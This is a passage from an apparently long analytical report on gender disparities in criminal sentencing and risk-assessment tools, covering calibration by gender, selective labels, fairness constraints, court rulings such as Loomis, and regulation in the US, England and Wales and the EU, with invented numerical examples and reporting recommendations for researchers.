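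The other party's gender can matter a great deal. *Language Models Show a "Women-Are-Wonderful" Effect in Blame Attribution* (2026) tested four models by asking whether the person describing a conflict was to blame. When changing that person's gender changed the verdict, the change favoured the woman 52% to 64% of the time, where an unbiased model would average 50%. For changes to the other party's gender, the figure was 69% to 84%. Part of the 23-point gap in GAMA-Bench may therefore come from favouring a wronged woman rather than from harshness towards a man.

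A sentencing test should likewise change the defendant's and the victim's gender separately. Hu and colleagues did this, and in at least three of the models they tested, a female victim changed the sentence length, with effects ranging from a 1% decrease to a 5% increase.

Results on private disputes do not predict how a model will handle a criminal case. GAMA-Bench found harsher treatment of men in every model family it covered, while Hu and colleagues found harsher sentencing of men in some models and of women in others, with opposite results even for two sizes of the same Qwen model. The studies used different models and languages as well as different tasks, so only a sentencing test on a particular model can show how that model treats defendants.

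### What a paired test can isolate

A paired test holds the crime itself fixed, which a comparison based on Starr's arrest codes does not. Both versions describe the same fraud, with the same loss and accomplices, so any difference in the model's output beyond random variation must come from the change in gender. Researchers can also choose which cases to include, and they don't have to assume anything about whether the original sentence was fair.

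However, the paired test covers only the last step. In the invented court described earlier, the 9-month gap came entirely from prosecutors' charge reductions. A model that had learned the judges' rule would give the same sentence in both versions of every file, so the test would show no gap. This is because the test changes the word "man" to "woman" but leaves the charge that a prosecutor chose for a man.

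The choice of files also affects the result. If 92% of them describe men, as in the FairLex training data, the average mainly describes how the model would treat a woman who had committed a typical man's crime. Researchers should report results for files that originally described men separately from those that originally described women.

Judges also react to things that a file may not mention. In *Man and Machine*, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) write that a judge can consider a defendant's expression of remorse, for example, but an automated tool working from recorded data cannot. If a judge found a woman's remorse more convincing than a man's, a paired test on the written facts would miss the difference.

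In *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?*, Wu (2026) had 20 models act as jurors in US criminal cases and varied what the defendant told the court, collecting 432,000 decisions. Emotional appeals sometimes backfired because the simulated jurors could treat them as signs of guilt. Researchers could test Starr's idea of selective sympathy in a model by attributing the same appeal to a man and a woman, though a written statement leaves out the defendant's voice and face.

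## Predicting reoffending instead of the sentence

A model trained on past sentences can at best copy the judges who imposed them. Many researchers therefore train their models to predict whether the person will reoffend. Like repayment of a loan, reoffending does not depend on the decision-maker's opinion. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi focused their review on risk prediction partly because later offences and missed court dates give a comparatively clear standard for judging a prediction.

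When the label is reoffending instead of the sentence, researchers ask whether a risk score means the same thing for a man as for a woman, rather than whether courts treated similar men and women alike. Answering the first question does not answer the second, because judges also punish people for the seriousness of the crime and to deter others, so a woman with a low risk of reoffending may still deserve a long sentence.

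### Calibration by gender

Women reoffend less often than men with similar records, so a score that ignores gender can overstate women's risk. For example, a hypothetical score based only on the length of the criminal record would give women and men with equally long records the same number, the average reoffending rate for that whole group.

| Criminal record | Men | Men who reoffend | Women | Women who reoffend | Score |
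|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 400 | 160 (40%) | 100 | 20 (20%) | 36% |
| Long | 400 | 240 (60%) | 100 | 40 (40%) | 56% |

The score is correct for each row as a whole. But it is 16 percentage points too high for women and 4 points too low for men, so it is not calibrated by gender. The errors differ in size because most of the people in each row are men. If $r_m$ and $r_w$ are the men's and women's reoffending rates for a given record, $p_m$ and $p_w$ are their shares of the people with that record, and $s$ is the score, then

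$$s-r_w=p_m(r_m-r_w),\qquad r_m-s=p_w(r_m-r_w)$$

The smaller group therefore bears most of the error.

Now suppose officials treat anyone above 50% as high risk. A score that ignores gender puts half the men and half the women in that category, which satisfies demographic parity. A score that uses gender gives a woman with a long record 40%, the same as a man with a short one. This score is calibrated, but it labels half the men and none of the women as high risk. A researcher who then imposed demographic parity could return to the score that overstates women's risk.

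A common measure of predictive performance, the *area under the curve* (AUC), would miss the problem. It is the chance that a randomly chosen person who reoffended had a higher score than a randomly chosen person who did not, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a review of pretrial tools that found values from 0.64 to 0.73. The AUC depends only on how the score ranks people, so adding 16 points to every woman's score would not change the AUC among women. In the example, the AUC is 0.60 for men and 0.62 for women, and neither value reveals the problem. According to the same review, very few validation studies report calibration.

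### Evidence from real risk scores

The main evidence comes from a study by Skeem, Monahan and Lowenkamp (2016), which Palo Alto University's *Gender Equality is an Inequality in Risk Assessment* summarises. They studied 14,310 federal offenders with scores from the Post Conviction Risk Assessment, which does not include gender. Probation officers use the assessment to decide which people starting supervision in the community need intensive services. It does not inform federal sentences.

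The researchers expected little gender bias. The score strongly predicted new arrests for both men and women, but it overestimated women's risk. Among people in the "moderate" band, with scores from 10 to 12, 52% of men and 37% of women reoffended. If women made up 12% of that band, their share of federal sentences in 2025, a single estimate for everyone would be about 50%, which is 13 points too high for the women and 2 points too low for the men.

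At a given score, men were 1.53 times as likely as women to be arrested for any crime and 2.27 times as likely to be arrested for a violent one. An earlier study of the same tool had found that a given score corresponded to roughly the same rearrest rate for Black and white offenders. Skeem and colleagues therefore object to treating race and gender as the same problem and leaving both out.

Women had slightly lower scores on average, entirely because of their shorter criminal records, but the gap in scores was too small to match the difference in arrests. The researchers suggest keeping the score and interpreting it differently for men and women. They caution that few tools have undergone this test, so the result may not apply to others.

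The evidence on COMPAS is less consistent. *Unequal Uncertainty* (Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) cites one study for the claim that COMPAS is calibrated by gender and another for the claim that it systematically places too many women in high-risk groups. Both claims can hardly be true of the same scores in the same population. Researchers can check the public COMPAS file, but it includes only about 1,400 women, an average of about 140 for each of the ten scores. A reoffending rate based on 140 women has a margin of error of about 8 percentage points, so it is sensible to merge neighbouring scores.

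Public Health Post's *Gendering Parole* reports a different pattern for one parole questionnaire. Women reoffended much less often overall than the men in an earlier study of the tool, but women and men rated high risk had similar rates of violence and serious property crime. A correction that suits the middle of the scale may therefore be wrong at the top, so researchers should check calibration at each risk level instead of subtracting a fixed amount from every woman's score.

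### The dispute over using gender in the score

Adding gender corrects the women's scores by raising the men's. In *State v. Loomis*, the judge sentenced Loomis to six years in prison and cited a COMPAS report that rated him a high risk, according to the ABA Journal's *Judges can consider predictive data on risk of reoffending in limited circumstances*. Loomis argued that using a report that took gender into account violated his right not to be sentenced on the basis of sex, according to MPR News' *Wisconsin Supreme Court allows offender risk test that considers gender* (2016).

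The Wisconsin Supreme Court (2016) unanimously ruled against Loomis. According to the Wisconsin State Public Defender's *SCOW upholds use of COMPAS at sentencing* (2016), the court reasoned that taking gender into account makes the tool more accurate because men reoffend more often than women. It also found that Loomis had not shown that the sentencing judge relied on his gender.

The first part fits the court's view that defendants have a right to be sentenced on accurate information. By the same reasoning, a woman could object to a score that leaves gender out. Few defendants could pass the test in the second part because the developer keeps the formula secret. Loomis could check the recorded answers about his criminal history but not how much his gender had added to the score.

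Loomis also objected that using the score meant sentencing him on group data. The broader objection to using gender is the same, that a man should not spend longer in prison because other men reoffend. The Wisconsin Supreme Court partly agreed with Loomis, holding that a score may not determine whether someone goes to prison or how severe the sentence is, and that making it the deciding factor would raise due process problems. Judges may use it only alongside other information about the individual.

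Defenders of risk scores can reply that all such predictions use information about groups. A score based on criminal history, for example, judges a person by what others with similar histories did. An expert for the defence in *Loomis* compared COMPAS to the way insurers identify risk. This reply is incomplete, because people acquire a criminal record through their own conduct (and the decisions of police and courts) but do not choose their gender. However, risk tools routinely use age, which people do not choose either.

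A better reply is that a woman is still judged by a group average when gender is left out. In the invented example, a woman with a long record gets a score of 56% because four fifths of the people with such records are men. That group resembles her less than women with long records do.

Skeem and colleagues also quote Frase and co-authors, who answer the complaint about fairness to men by arguing that women may fairly receive milder sanctions for their lower risk as long as men's sanctions remain proportionate to their offences and records. On this view, the crime sets the maximum punishment for everybody, and low risk can only reduce it. A man could still complain that he serves longer than a woman who committed the same crime, but he could not claim that his sentence was longer than his crime deserved. People who think equal crimes require equal punishment will not accept this, however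 well calibrated the scores are. The argument for interpreting risk scores differently by gender is easier to accept when the scores are used to decide who gets supervision or treatment.

Wisconsin judges must see warnings with the score. The warnings about accuracy cover the secret formula, the lack of a Wisconsin validation study, possible overclassification of minorities and the need for regular updates, but do not mention gender. Sargeant and colleagues doubt that the warnings help much, because judges are poorly equipped to evaluate such tools and tend to stay close to a number once they have seen it.

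Judges may also adjust for gender themselves. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* quotes a study of Virginia judges by Stevenson and Doleac, which found that defendants who were female, unemployed or married received sentences 4% to 18% shorter than others with the same risk score. If a score overstates women's risk, some of the apparent leniency toward women corrects that error.

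### Faults of the new label

New arrests and convictions are only a proxy for reoffending. The chance of a new arrest is the product of two others:

$$P(\text{rearrest})=P(\text{reoffends})\times P(\text{arrest}\mid\text{reoffends})$$

Leaving aside arrests of innocent people, men and women can differ in rearrest because they reoffend at different rates, because police catch them at different rates, or both. In the moderate band that Skeem and colleagues studied, the women could have reoffended as often as the men if police caught women only 71% as often as men for the same offences, which would be a large difference in policing. The rearrest gap was even wider for violent crime, where officers presumably have less freedom to ignore an offence. Lenient policing therefore probably doesn't explain the whole gap, but nobody can calculate from arrest records how much it explains.

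This uncertainty also affects the case for putting gender in the score. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* quotes Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, who give the example of neighbourhood. Someone in a heavily policed area is more likely to be rearrested than someone who behaves the same way elsewhere, so adding neighbourhood to a model can improve its predictions of arrest while making its predictions of crime worse. Gender could have the same effect. If police are reluctant to arrest women, a score calibrated to arrests understates how often women offend.

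Measuring reoffending by convictions instead of arrests excludes some mistaken arrests but adds the effects of prosecutors' and courts' decisions. Gaebler and colleagues estimated that prosecutors in one county were 2.5 percentage points less likely to charge women than men with similar files. A risk score trained to predict reconviction would reflect any such leniency, along with the effects of plea bargaining. Models that predict only violent crime have few examples to learn from because rearrests for violence are rare.

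Another fault is that people in custody cannot reoffend in the community. Researchers call this the *selective labels* problem, because an earlier decision determines whose outcome they can observe. Suppose that among 100 men and 100 women, half of each group have a 60% chance of reoffending and the other half 20%. The judge can tell high-risk from low-risk people, but the files do not record the difference. If the judge imprisons 40 of the 50 high-risk men and only 10 of the 50 high-risk women, about 27% of the released men will reoffend, compared with 38% of the released women. A model trained on these records would predict a higher risk for women, although the two original groups were equally likely to reoffend.

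In this case, leniency towards women makes them look more dangerous while lenient policing makes them look safer, and the two errors may not cancel out. Selective labels were less of a problem for Skeem and colleagues because their sample included people on supervision after prison, but the problem directly affects studies of bail and probation decisions.

Researchers can reduce the problem of missing outcomes in some courts. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a bail study by Kleinberg and colleagues, who used the random assignment of cases to strict and lenient judges. The lenient judges released people whom the strict ones would have detained, so their cases supplied some of the missing outcomes. For defendants whom even the most lenient judges detained, the researchers had to try different assumptions. Stevenson and Doleac gave detained people the reoffending rate of released people with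 the same score, which ignores anything else the judge saw.

### A field experiment on showing judges the score

A well-calibrated score may still have unexpected effects when a judge reads it. Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2020), in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, tested for such effects in Dane County, Wisconsin, using the Public Safety Assessment. This tool estimates the risk that an arrested person will miss court, commit a new crime or commit a new violent crime before the case ends. It uses nine facts about criminal history plus age, but not gender or race.

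Court staff calculated the scores for every case and showed them to the judge only if the case number ended in an even digit. The judge then either released the person on a signed promise to return or required a cash bond. The preliminary data cover 1,891 cases, 400 of them with female defendants. These are the shares who had to pay a cash bond, calculated from the published counts:

| | Women | Men | Gap |
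|---|---|---|---|
| Judge did not see the score | 20.9% (41 of 196) | 26.4% (197 of 747) | 5.5 points |
| Judge saw the score | 16.2% (33 of 204) | 28.2% (210 of 744) | 12.0 points |

The gap more than doubled, although the score ignores gender. But the change was about 6.6 points, with a margin of error of about 9, so it could be due to chance.

Imai and colleagues went further and asked whether the judge treated men and women of the same risk alike. They sorted cases by how the person would behave under each decision. "Safe" people would stay out of trouble whatever the judge did, "risky" people would offend regardless, and the groups in between would offend only if the bond was too low. For each risk type $r$, the gap in cash bonds is

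$$\Delta_r(z)=\big|P(D(z)\ge1\mid m,R=r)-P(D(z)\ge1\mid w,R=r)\big|$$

where $z$ is 1 if the judge sees the score and 0 otherwise, $D(z)\ge1$ means a cash bond, and $R$ is the risk type. A positive value of $\Delta_r(1)-\Delta_r(0)$ means that showing the score widened the gap.

Nobody can observe a person's risk type, because each person experiences only one decision. Imai and colleagues estimated it from recorded facts, assuming that the judge knew nothing else that mattered. The score seemed to make the judge more lenient towards women at every risk level and somewhat harsher towards riskier men. The gender gap widened most clearly for violent crime, where the change was statistically significant for every risk group except the safe one. But only 109 of the 1,891 cases involved a new violent crime, and only a few of those defendants were women. The researchers call the evidence suggestive.

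Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report no significant effect from this experiment, for men or women. This is compatible with Imai and colleagues' result on gender because the two measure different things. The null result concerns how often the judge's decisions were wrong about who would reoffend, while Imai and colleagues' result concerns how often men and women of the same estimated risk had to pay. In Yi-Jen Ho's study of sentencing tools, recommendations helped to reduce judges' leniency towards women, an effect in the opposite direction to the one Imai and colleagues found. Testing the score alone could not have predicted either result.

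### Whether fairness constraints reduce accuracy

Sam Corbett-Davies, Sharad Goel and colleagues have argued that making risk scores meet common definitions of fairness sacrifices some public safety, at least in theory. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice*, by Ignacio Cofone and Warut Khern-am-nuai, disputes this with data from COMPAS.

Its main results concern race. The authors compared Black people with others who had similar recorded characteristics, using weighting, matching and a machine-learning method called a causal forest. They estimate that being Black raised the risk score by 12% to 19%. They attribute this to race itself, with criminal history held equal, but the variables they list include no count of earlier arrests or convictions. If the analysis lacked that information, part of the effect may reflect differences in criminal history. An appendix gives estimates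 for marital status and age but not for gender, although the data include it.

Cofone and Khern-am-nuai also found that an ordinary model widened the racial difference. Black people were 2.07 times as likely as others to have a high score in the data and 2.66 times as likely in the model's predictions. They blame this on using rearrest as the label. But turning probabilities into yes-or-no predictions can widen a gap even when the label has no fault, as happened with the 20 men and 10 women in the first invented example.

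To test the cost of fairness, they compared ordinary and constrained models with records of who reoffended within two years. Their tables of correct and incorrect predictions cover 1,244 people and give these totals:

| Model | People predicted to be high risk | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, first test | 300 | 74.2% |
| With demographic parity between races | 23 | 65.9% |
| Ordinary, second test | 431 | 76.5% |
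| With an equalized odds constraint | 219 | 75.9% |
| Low risk for everyone | 0 | 64.5% |

Demographic parity clearly reduced measured accuracy. The constrained model achieved parity by predicting low risk for 98% of people, and it was barely more accurate than a rule that predicts low risk for everyone. (The article defines a "positive" prediction as high risk at one point and as low risk in its conclusion. Only the second definition fits these tables.)

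Imposing equalized odds lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point, which supports the claim that a fairness constraint can have little effect on accuracy. But the model did not come close to equalizing both error rates. The racial gap in low-risk predictions fell from 17 points to 5 among people who were not rearrested, but only from 26 points to 21 among those who were. Accuracy may have fallen so little because most of the second gap remained.

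The authors do not dispute the measured losses, but they argue that rearrest is the wrong standard because police arrest Black people more readily than white people for the same conduct. A model that disagrees with biased arrest records could therefore be more accurate about crime. The argument is logically sound, but, as they acknowledge, it works only if the constraint corrects for the bias by roughly the right amount.

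The parity model predicted low risk for 277 more people than the ordinary model. Judged by rearrest, the change added 190 mistakes and removed 87. For the parity model to match the ordinary model's accuracy about actual crime, at least 52 of those 190 rearrested people, or 27%, must have committed no new crime, even if none of the 87 committed one that went undetected. The article offers evidence of racial bias in arrests but doesn't estimate how many of these people were innocent, so its data do not show that demographic parity was achieved without losing accuracy.

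For gender, the same argument could lead to the opposite conclusion, because correcting the records for any police leniency towards women would raise women's risk scores. If the records are accurate, a constraint that makes men's and women's predictions more alike adds errors of the kind Skeem and colleagues found. A researcher who claims that such a constraint does not reduce accuracy therefore needs evidence about how police treat men and women who commit the same offences, which neither COMPAS nor the sentencing datasets contain.

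## When closing the gap is the wrong target

A fairness method moves a model's predictions towards a target, but sentencing data cannot show that the target is right, because they record the sentences courts imposed and not the sentences people deserved. Matching past sentences therefore does not make a model just, and neither does equalising its predicted sentences between men and women.

If every prison sentence in a dataset doubled, for men and women alike, a model retrained on that data would predict sentences twice as long. A model that had demographic parity before would still have it, and it would explain the same share of the variation in sentences. The paper's results would therefore look the same, even though everyone would spend twice as long in prison.

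Closing a gap can even create a bias. In the earlier example, the judge gave sole carers 20 months and everyone else 40, regardless of gender, and women's sentences were on average 7 months shorter than men's. A model could close this gap by adding 7 months to every woman's prediction. It would then predict 47 months for women who were not sole carers and 40 for men in the same position. The judge gave both groups 40 months, so the correction would introduce a gender bias that was absent from the judge's decisions.

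### Men's level, women's level or something between

A researcher who decides to remove the adjusted gap must still choose whether to lower men's sentences, raise women's, or do some of both. The table uses Starr's estimates to show how much depends on that choice. Its last row is a compromise that keeps total prison time constant.

| Target | Women's average | Men's average | Total prison time |
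|---|---|---|---|
| Men's level | +15.3 months | No change | +5% |
| Women's level | No change | −25.1 months | −36% |
| Between the two | +13.4 months | −3.2 months | No change |

For the roughly 232,000 people in the sample, the first option would add about 57,000 years of imprisonment and the second would remove about 392,000. All three options close the adjusted gap, so a fairness measure cannot be used to choose between them.

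Starr suggests that leniency towards women, a small minority of defendants, might not trouble policymakers. But she asks why men are treated so harshly if women are not. Over two million American men were in prison or jail when she wrote, and men in the criminal justice system are mostly poor and disproportionately nonwhite.

Her question puts the burden of proof on anyone who defends the men's sentences, who must explain why men need an extra 25 months if the shorter sentences are enough for women. *Flipping the Script on Criminal Justice Risk Assessment* (Meyer, Horowitz and colleagues, 2022) cites research suggesting that longer sentences add little deterrence and do little or nothing for rehabilitation, which is a reason to prefer the women's shorter sentences. On the other hand, people in prison cannot commit crimes outside it. Men reoffend more often than women with the same risk score,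 so shortening men's sentences could lead to more new crimes than women's reoffending rates would suggest. Anyone who thinks men already get what they deserve will conclude that courts punish women too little, and sentencing data cannot refute that view.

The compromise is harder to defend on principle, because it depends on each gender's share of defendants. Fair regression gave a common average sentence of 50.6 months for the federal courts, where few defendants are women. If half the defendants were women, the average would be 43 months for the same crimes.

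Wilson argues that leniency without a good reason also harms women, because it supports the idea that they are too weak to run a complex crime or endure prison. Employers may use similar ideas when they choose men for leadership jobs. This is a reason to stop treating women as a special case, but courts could do that by giving men the same leniency instead of giving women longer sentences.

Courts face a similar choice when a law treats men and women differently. In *Sessions v. Morales-Santana* (2017), the U.S. Supreme Court found that a citizenship law unconstitutionally favoured unmarried mothers over unmarried fathers. The Court could have made treatment equal by giving fathers the mothers' shorter residence requirement or by applying the fathers' longer one to both. It chose the longer requirement for future cases because it thought Congress would have preferred that.

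### Reasons for keeping a difference

The main arguments for keeping part of the gap concern children and histories of abuse. Starr cites research showing that female defendants are far more likely than men to have main or sole custody of children, and that children are more likely to enter foster care when a woman is imprisoned than when a man is. She also found a slightly smaller gap in the seven states with federal women's prisons (56%, against 63% elsewhere). This may be because judges are reluctant to send women far from their families, although other features of those states could explain the difference.

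The United Nations General Assembly accepted much of this argument in 2010, when it adopted the Bangkok Rules, non-binding standards for the treatment of women prisoners and for alternatives to prison. The rules call for alternatives that take account of women's caring responsibilities and the abuse many have suffered. Courts should prefer non-custodial sentences for pregnant women and women with dependent children, where possible and appropriate, but may still consider prison if the offence is serious or violent or the woman remains dangerous. Under the rules, providing for women's distinctive needs is not discrimination.

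Starr replies that most defendants of both genders have suffered serious hardship, have mental health or addiction problems, have young children or followed somebody else into crime. She suggests that if officials are comfortable considering these things for women, lawmakers should openly reconsider their place in sentencing generally. Many studies find that a father's imprisonment harms his children even if he did not have custody. The Bangkok Rules state that some of their provisions, including those on parental responsibilities, also concern men.

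Extending these reasons to men would not close the whole gap. If every sole carer gets a shorter sentence, women's average sentence will still be shorter, because more of them are sole carers. Pregnancy applies almost only to women. A model should therefore treat carers alike whatever their gender, and conditional demographic parity could require this. But the federal files record dependents rather than custody, so researchers cannot impose that requirement with those data.

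The same distinction applies to abuse. A judge who shortens a sentence because a violent partner forced the defendant to take part has a reason that would also cover a man, unlike a judge who assumes that women generally act under such pressure. Official findings cannot show how often each happens. Starr found that women received the formal departure for duress or coercion five times as often as men, but only 0.4% of women received it.

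### What American law allows

Under the U.S. Constitution's guarantee of equal protection, officials who treat people differently because of their gender need what the Supreme Court calls an "exceedingly persuasive justification". Starr bases her objection to statistical discrimination on *J.E.B. v. Alabama* (1994). Alabama had sued a man to establish that he was a child's father and make him pay support. It used nine of its ten discretionary challenges to remove men from the jury, arguing that men might sympathise with him. The Court held that the state could not exclude jurors because of their gender.

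The ruling concerned jurors, so it does not directly settle how courts may use gender in sentencing. But if a state may not infer a juror's sympathies from gender, it is hard to see why it could infer a defendant's dangerousness from gender. *Loomis* allowed a risk score that used gender, but it did not resolve this question because Loomis had argued from due process rather than equal protection.

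Courts will rarely overturn a sentence because of a statistical gap alone. In *McCleskey v. Kemp* (1987), the Supreme Court considered a study that found racial disparities in Georgia's death sentences. It upheld McCleskey's sentence because he had not proved that anyone acted with a discriminatory purpose in his own case. A man who challenged his sentence by citing Starr's 63% gap would probably have to prove the same thing.

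Fairness methods that use the defendant's gender to make predictions also raise an equal protection problem. In the earlier table of fifths, fair regression raised a woman's predicted sentence from 25 months to 38.2. A court that followed the adjusted prediction would add about 13 months to her sentence because she was a woman, and would have to justify the increase.

In November 2025, the U.S. Sentencing Commission deleted a policy statement from the federal Guidelines Manual that listed sex among the factors that "are not relevant in the determination of a sentence" (reproduced in the Commission's *Simplification Summary Chart*, 2025). It also deleted most departures and the other policy statements on personal characteristics. According to the Commission's *Annotated 2025 Chapter 1* (2025), the guidelines themselves remain neutral as to sex, and judges may still consider the whole person.

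The deletion does not permit judges to sentence by gender, because the Constitution still applies. The U.S. Sentencing Commission calls the change "outcome neutral" in its introduction to the *Compilation of Deleted Departure Provisions* (2025). Judges can use the facts that once supported a departure to justify a *variance*, which is a sentence outside the guideline range based on the general statutory factors.

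The current manual no longer has a departure for family hardship, so researchers probably cannot use it as a variable for new cases. Criminal Legal News' *U.S. Sentencing Commission 2026 Amendments to the Federal Sentencing Guidelines* lists drug offences, monetary thresholds and multiple counts among the subjects of the amendments for November 2026, but not gender.

### Rules in England and Wales and the EU

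In England and Wales, a court can ask a probation officer for a pre-sentence report on the offender's background and the suitable sentences. In March 2025 the Sentencing Council, an independent body that writes guidelines for judges there, published guidance under which courts would normally request a report for people in certain groups, including women, young adults, members of ethnic, cultural or faith minorities, and sole or primary carers.

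Critics called this two-tier justice, because a report can give a court reasons to avoid prison. Defenders answered that a report only informs the judge and does not require a shorter sentence. Both points are correct, since better information can change a sentence without anyone granting a discount. The list also included being a woman alongside being a carer, although men can have caring responsibilities too.

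The Council suspended the guideline the day before it was due to take effect. Parliament then passed the Sentencing Guidelines (Pre-sentence Reports) Act 2025, which prevents the Council from basing its guidance about pre-sentence reports on offenders' personal characteristics. The Act gives race, religion or belief, and cultural background as examples. It does not mention sex, but the examples are not exhaustive. The guideline that took effect in September 2025 left out the list of groups. Courts can still request a report on any offender, including a woman whose children or history of abuse might affect the sentence.

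The European Union's AI Act (2024) regulates systems according to their intended use. Systems that help judges research and interpret facts and law, or apply the law to a particular case, count as high-risk, so a tool that recommended sentences would almost certainly qualify. Its provider would have to manage risks, check the data for bias, document accuracy and make human oversight possible. The Act's introductory text adds that humans must make the final decision. Since February 2025, the Act has also banned predicting, from profiling or personality traits alone, that a person will commit a crime.

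The AI Act exempts systems developed solely for scientific research, so a benchmark experiment does not create the same duties as a tool for judges. The Act prescribes no fairness measure, so a provider of such a tool would still have to choose between parity and calibration. The duties for high-risk systems were originally due to apply from August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as tools for judges, so developers should check which date applies.

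The EU also funds a project to build a "gender-sensitive" AI system for predicting reoffending, with partners in Greece, Bulgaria, Portugal and Cyprus. In *Report on the relevance of gender and other sensitive characteristics*, Tsvetilova (2025) recommends human oversight, transparency and a code of conduct for legal professionals who use AI. These safeguards may help people notice and challenge a bad prediction, but they do not settle whether a woman's lower risk should shorten her sentence.

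### Comparing algorithms, auditing courts and advising on sentences

Researchers use models of past sentences for three purposes, and each requires different evidence.

| Use | Question | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing algorithms | Which method reduces a chosen measure at the least cost in accuracy? | Repeated tests on the same data |
| Auditing courts | Did courts treat similar men and women alike? | Suitable control variables, and records of people who left the process early |
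| Advising on sentences | What sentence should this person receive? | A justified target, trials with judges, and a way for defendants to challenge the result |

Researchers can compare algorithms without assuming that the courts were just. If one method leaves a gap of 1 percentage point and another leaves 3 at the same accuracy, the first is better at reducing that gap. Researchers could learn the same thing from invented data. But the result is not evidence that the first method recommends better sentences, because the benchmark does not include the right sentence for each case.

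An audit studies what courts did, so it can use past sentences as they are. The difficulty is deciding which cases count as similar, for example, whether to match them by arrest offence or final charge.

Advice to judges can affect only the decisions judges make. A tool that takes the charge and offence level as given keeps any bias they contain. Starr notes that people have cited gender disparities as a reason to limit judges' discretion, but such limits typically give prosecutors more power. If prosecutors cause much of the gap, the limits could backfire. A sentencing tool could backfire in the same way if judges felt obliged to follow it, because prosecutors would still influence the facts it used.

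The judge's response is also unpredictable. In the Dane County experiment, the gender gap in cash bonds appeared to widen when the judge saw a score that ignored gender. Only a trial with real judges could show whether a tool that passes a fairness test reduces a gap in practice.

### A model meant to protect defendants

Meyer and colleagues designed their model, the one from the American Civil Liberties Union and its partners mentioned earlier, to influence real cases on the defendant's behalf. Most risk tools estimate the danger a defendant poses to society, but this one estimates the defendant's risk of receiving an unusually long federal sentence. Horowitz, Lum and colleagues explain in *What if Algorithms Worked for Accused People, Instead of Against Them* that judges, prosecutors and parole boards receive algorithms while accused people get little support.

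The team used 57,080 sentences from 2016 and 2017 in the JUSTFAIR data. Since nobody had recorded which sentences were unusually long, they first had to create that label. They trained a model on factors they considered legally relevant, including the offence, criminal history, guideline calculation and statutory minimum. For each case $x$, it predicts an average sentence $f(x)$ and a standard deviation $s(x)$, which measures how much sentences in such cases vary. It flags a sentence $Y$ if

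$$Y>f(x)+1.28\,s(x)$$

If sentences are normally distributed, about 10% should exceed this limit. (The published formula subtracts the last term, but the description fits adding it, as done here.) If similar cases average 60 months with a standard deviation of 15, the limit is about 79 months. If they average 6 months with a standard deviation of 3, the limit is just under 10, so the model can also flag short sentences. The model explained 89% of the variation in new cases and flagged about 6% of sentences, fewer than the intended 10%, because it slightly overestimated how much sentences vary.

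A second model predicts who will receive a flagged sentence from factors the team thought should not matter. These include the defendant's gender, race, age, education and citizenship, the judge's gender and race, the party of the president who appointed the judge, and the court's location. The model's AUC is 0.64, similar to that of many tools that predict reoffending.

The team divided people into five equal groups by predicted risk. In the highest-risk group, about 12% had a flagged sentence, twice the average rate. If lawyers warned everyone in that group, about seven in eight warnings would be false alarms.

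That accuracy may be acceptable for some uses but not others. Meyer and colleagues suggest that public defenders could consult the scores during plea bargaining, and that prisoners could use the models to support requests for a shorter sentence or clemency. A false alarm might mean some extra preparation for a defence lawyer, while a false "high risk" label for reoffending could lead to years in prison for a defendant.

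The first objection to the model is that it measures harshness against what courts already do. If every sentence doubled, the model would still flag roughly the same people. Meyer and colleagues admit that their definition treats all but the most extreme sentences as reasonable, and that critics might prefer the standards of other countries. They also accept the opposite criticism, that judges may have good reasons for a long sentence that are missing from the data.

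The supposedly relevant factors can also be biased. Meyer and colleagues cite evidence that, after a change in the rules, many more drug cases had recorded weights just above the threshold for harsher punishment, especially cases with Black and Hispanic defendants. A similar bias could arise by gender. If officials recognise a woman's minor role but not a man's, he gets a higher offence level, which raises his predicted sentence and makes his actual sentence look normal.

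The list of irrelevant factors is also open to dispute. It includes age, but the last edition of the guidelines that provided for departures let judges consider a defendant's youth, or old age combined with infirmity. The second model may therefore treat a lawful reason for a shorter sentence as a sign of unfairness.

Comparing women with everyone else can also hide harsh sentences. Suppose that in otherwise identical cases men average 60 months and women 50, with a standard deviation of 10 months in each group, and 12% of defendants are women. The limit is then about 72 months, which flags 11% of the men and 1% of the women. A woman sentenced to 66 months is not flagged, although about 95% of women in her position receive less. If there is a good reason for the women's lower average, the model has missed a harsh sentence. If the lower average comes from favouritism, she has only received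 less favouritism than most other women.

The model flags only long sentences, so acting on its flags can shorten sentences but not lengthen them. That fits its purpose, but the model cannot serve as a neutral audit of the gender gap because it does not flag undue leniency.

Horowitz told Government Technology that the team was "not so sure that this algorithm will or should be used". The model was still a prototype, and judges might resist being told they were probably biased. One aim of the project was to make people think critically about all risk tools. Meyer and colleagues hope that anyone who rejects their model for its flaws will apply the same objections to tools that score defendants. This is a fair request, but flaws in other tools do not make this model reliable.

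### What a paper should report

A paper that tests a fairness method on sentencing data should state the following:

1. **Label.** Authors should name the decision that the model predicts, who made it and which outcome they coded as 1. For sentence length, they should also explain how they counted probation, life imprisonment and missing values.

2. **Controls.** They should list the case characteristics held equal and the stage at which officials settled each one. If the data allow it, they should give results with the arrest offence and again with the final offence level. They should also identify the edition of the guidelines. The U.S. Sentencing Commission's *2026 Amendments to the Sentencing Guidelines, Policy Statements, and Official Commentary* (2026) replace the rules for combining several counts, so the same convictions may produce different offence levels before and after the change.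 Authors should disclose changes to the variables too. Meyer and colleagues, for instance, reported that they removed a predictor after first training their model because they thought it had nothing to do with unjustified disparities.

3. **Direction of change for each group.** The paper should show men's and women's average predictions before and after the fairness method, the share of each group whose predictions rose, and the largest individual increases. A smaller gap could mean longer sentences for women, shorter ones for men, or both.

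4. **Uncertainty for women.** Each rate needs a margin of error and the number of women behind it. For a gap between two rates $p_m$ and $p_w$, based on $n_m$ men and $n_w$ women, the approximate 95% margin is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p_m(1-p_m)}{n_m}+\frac{p_w(1-p_w)}{n_w}}$$

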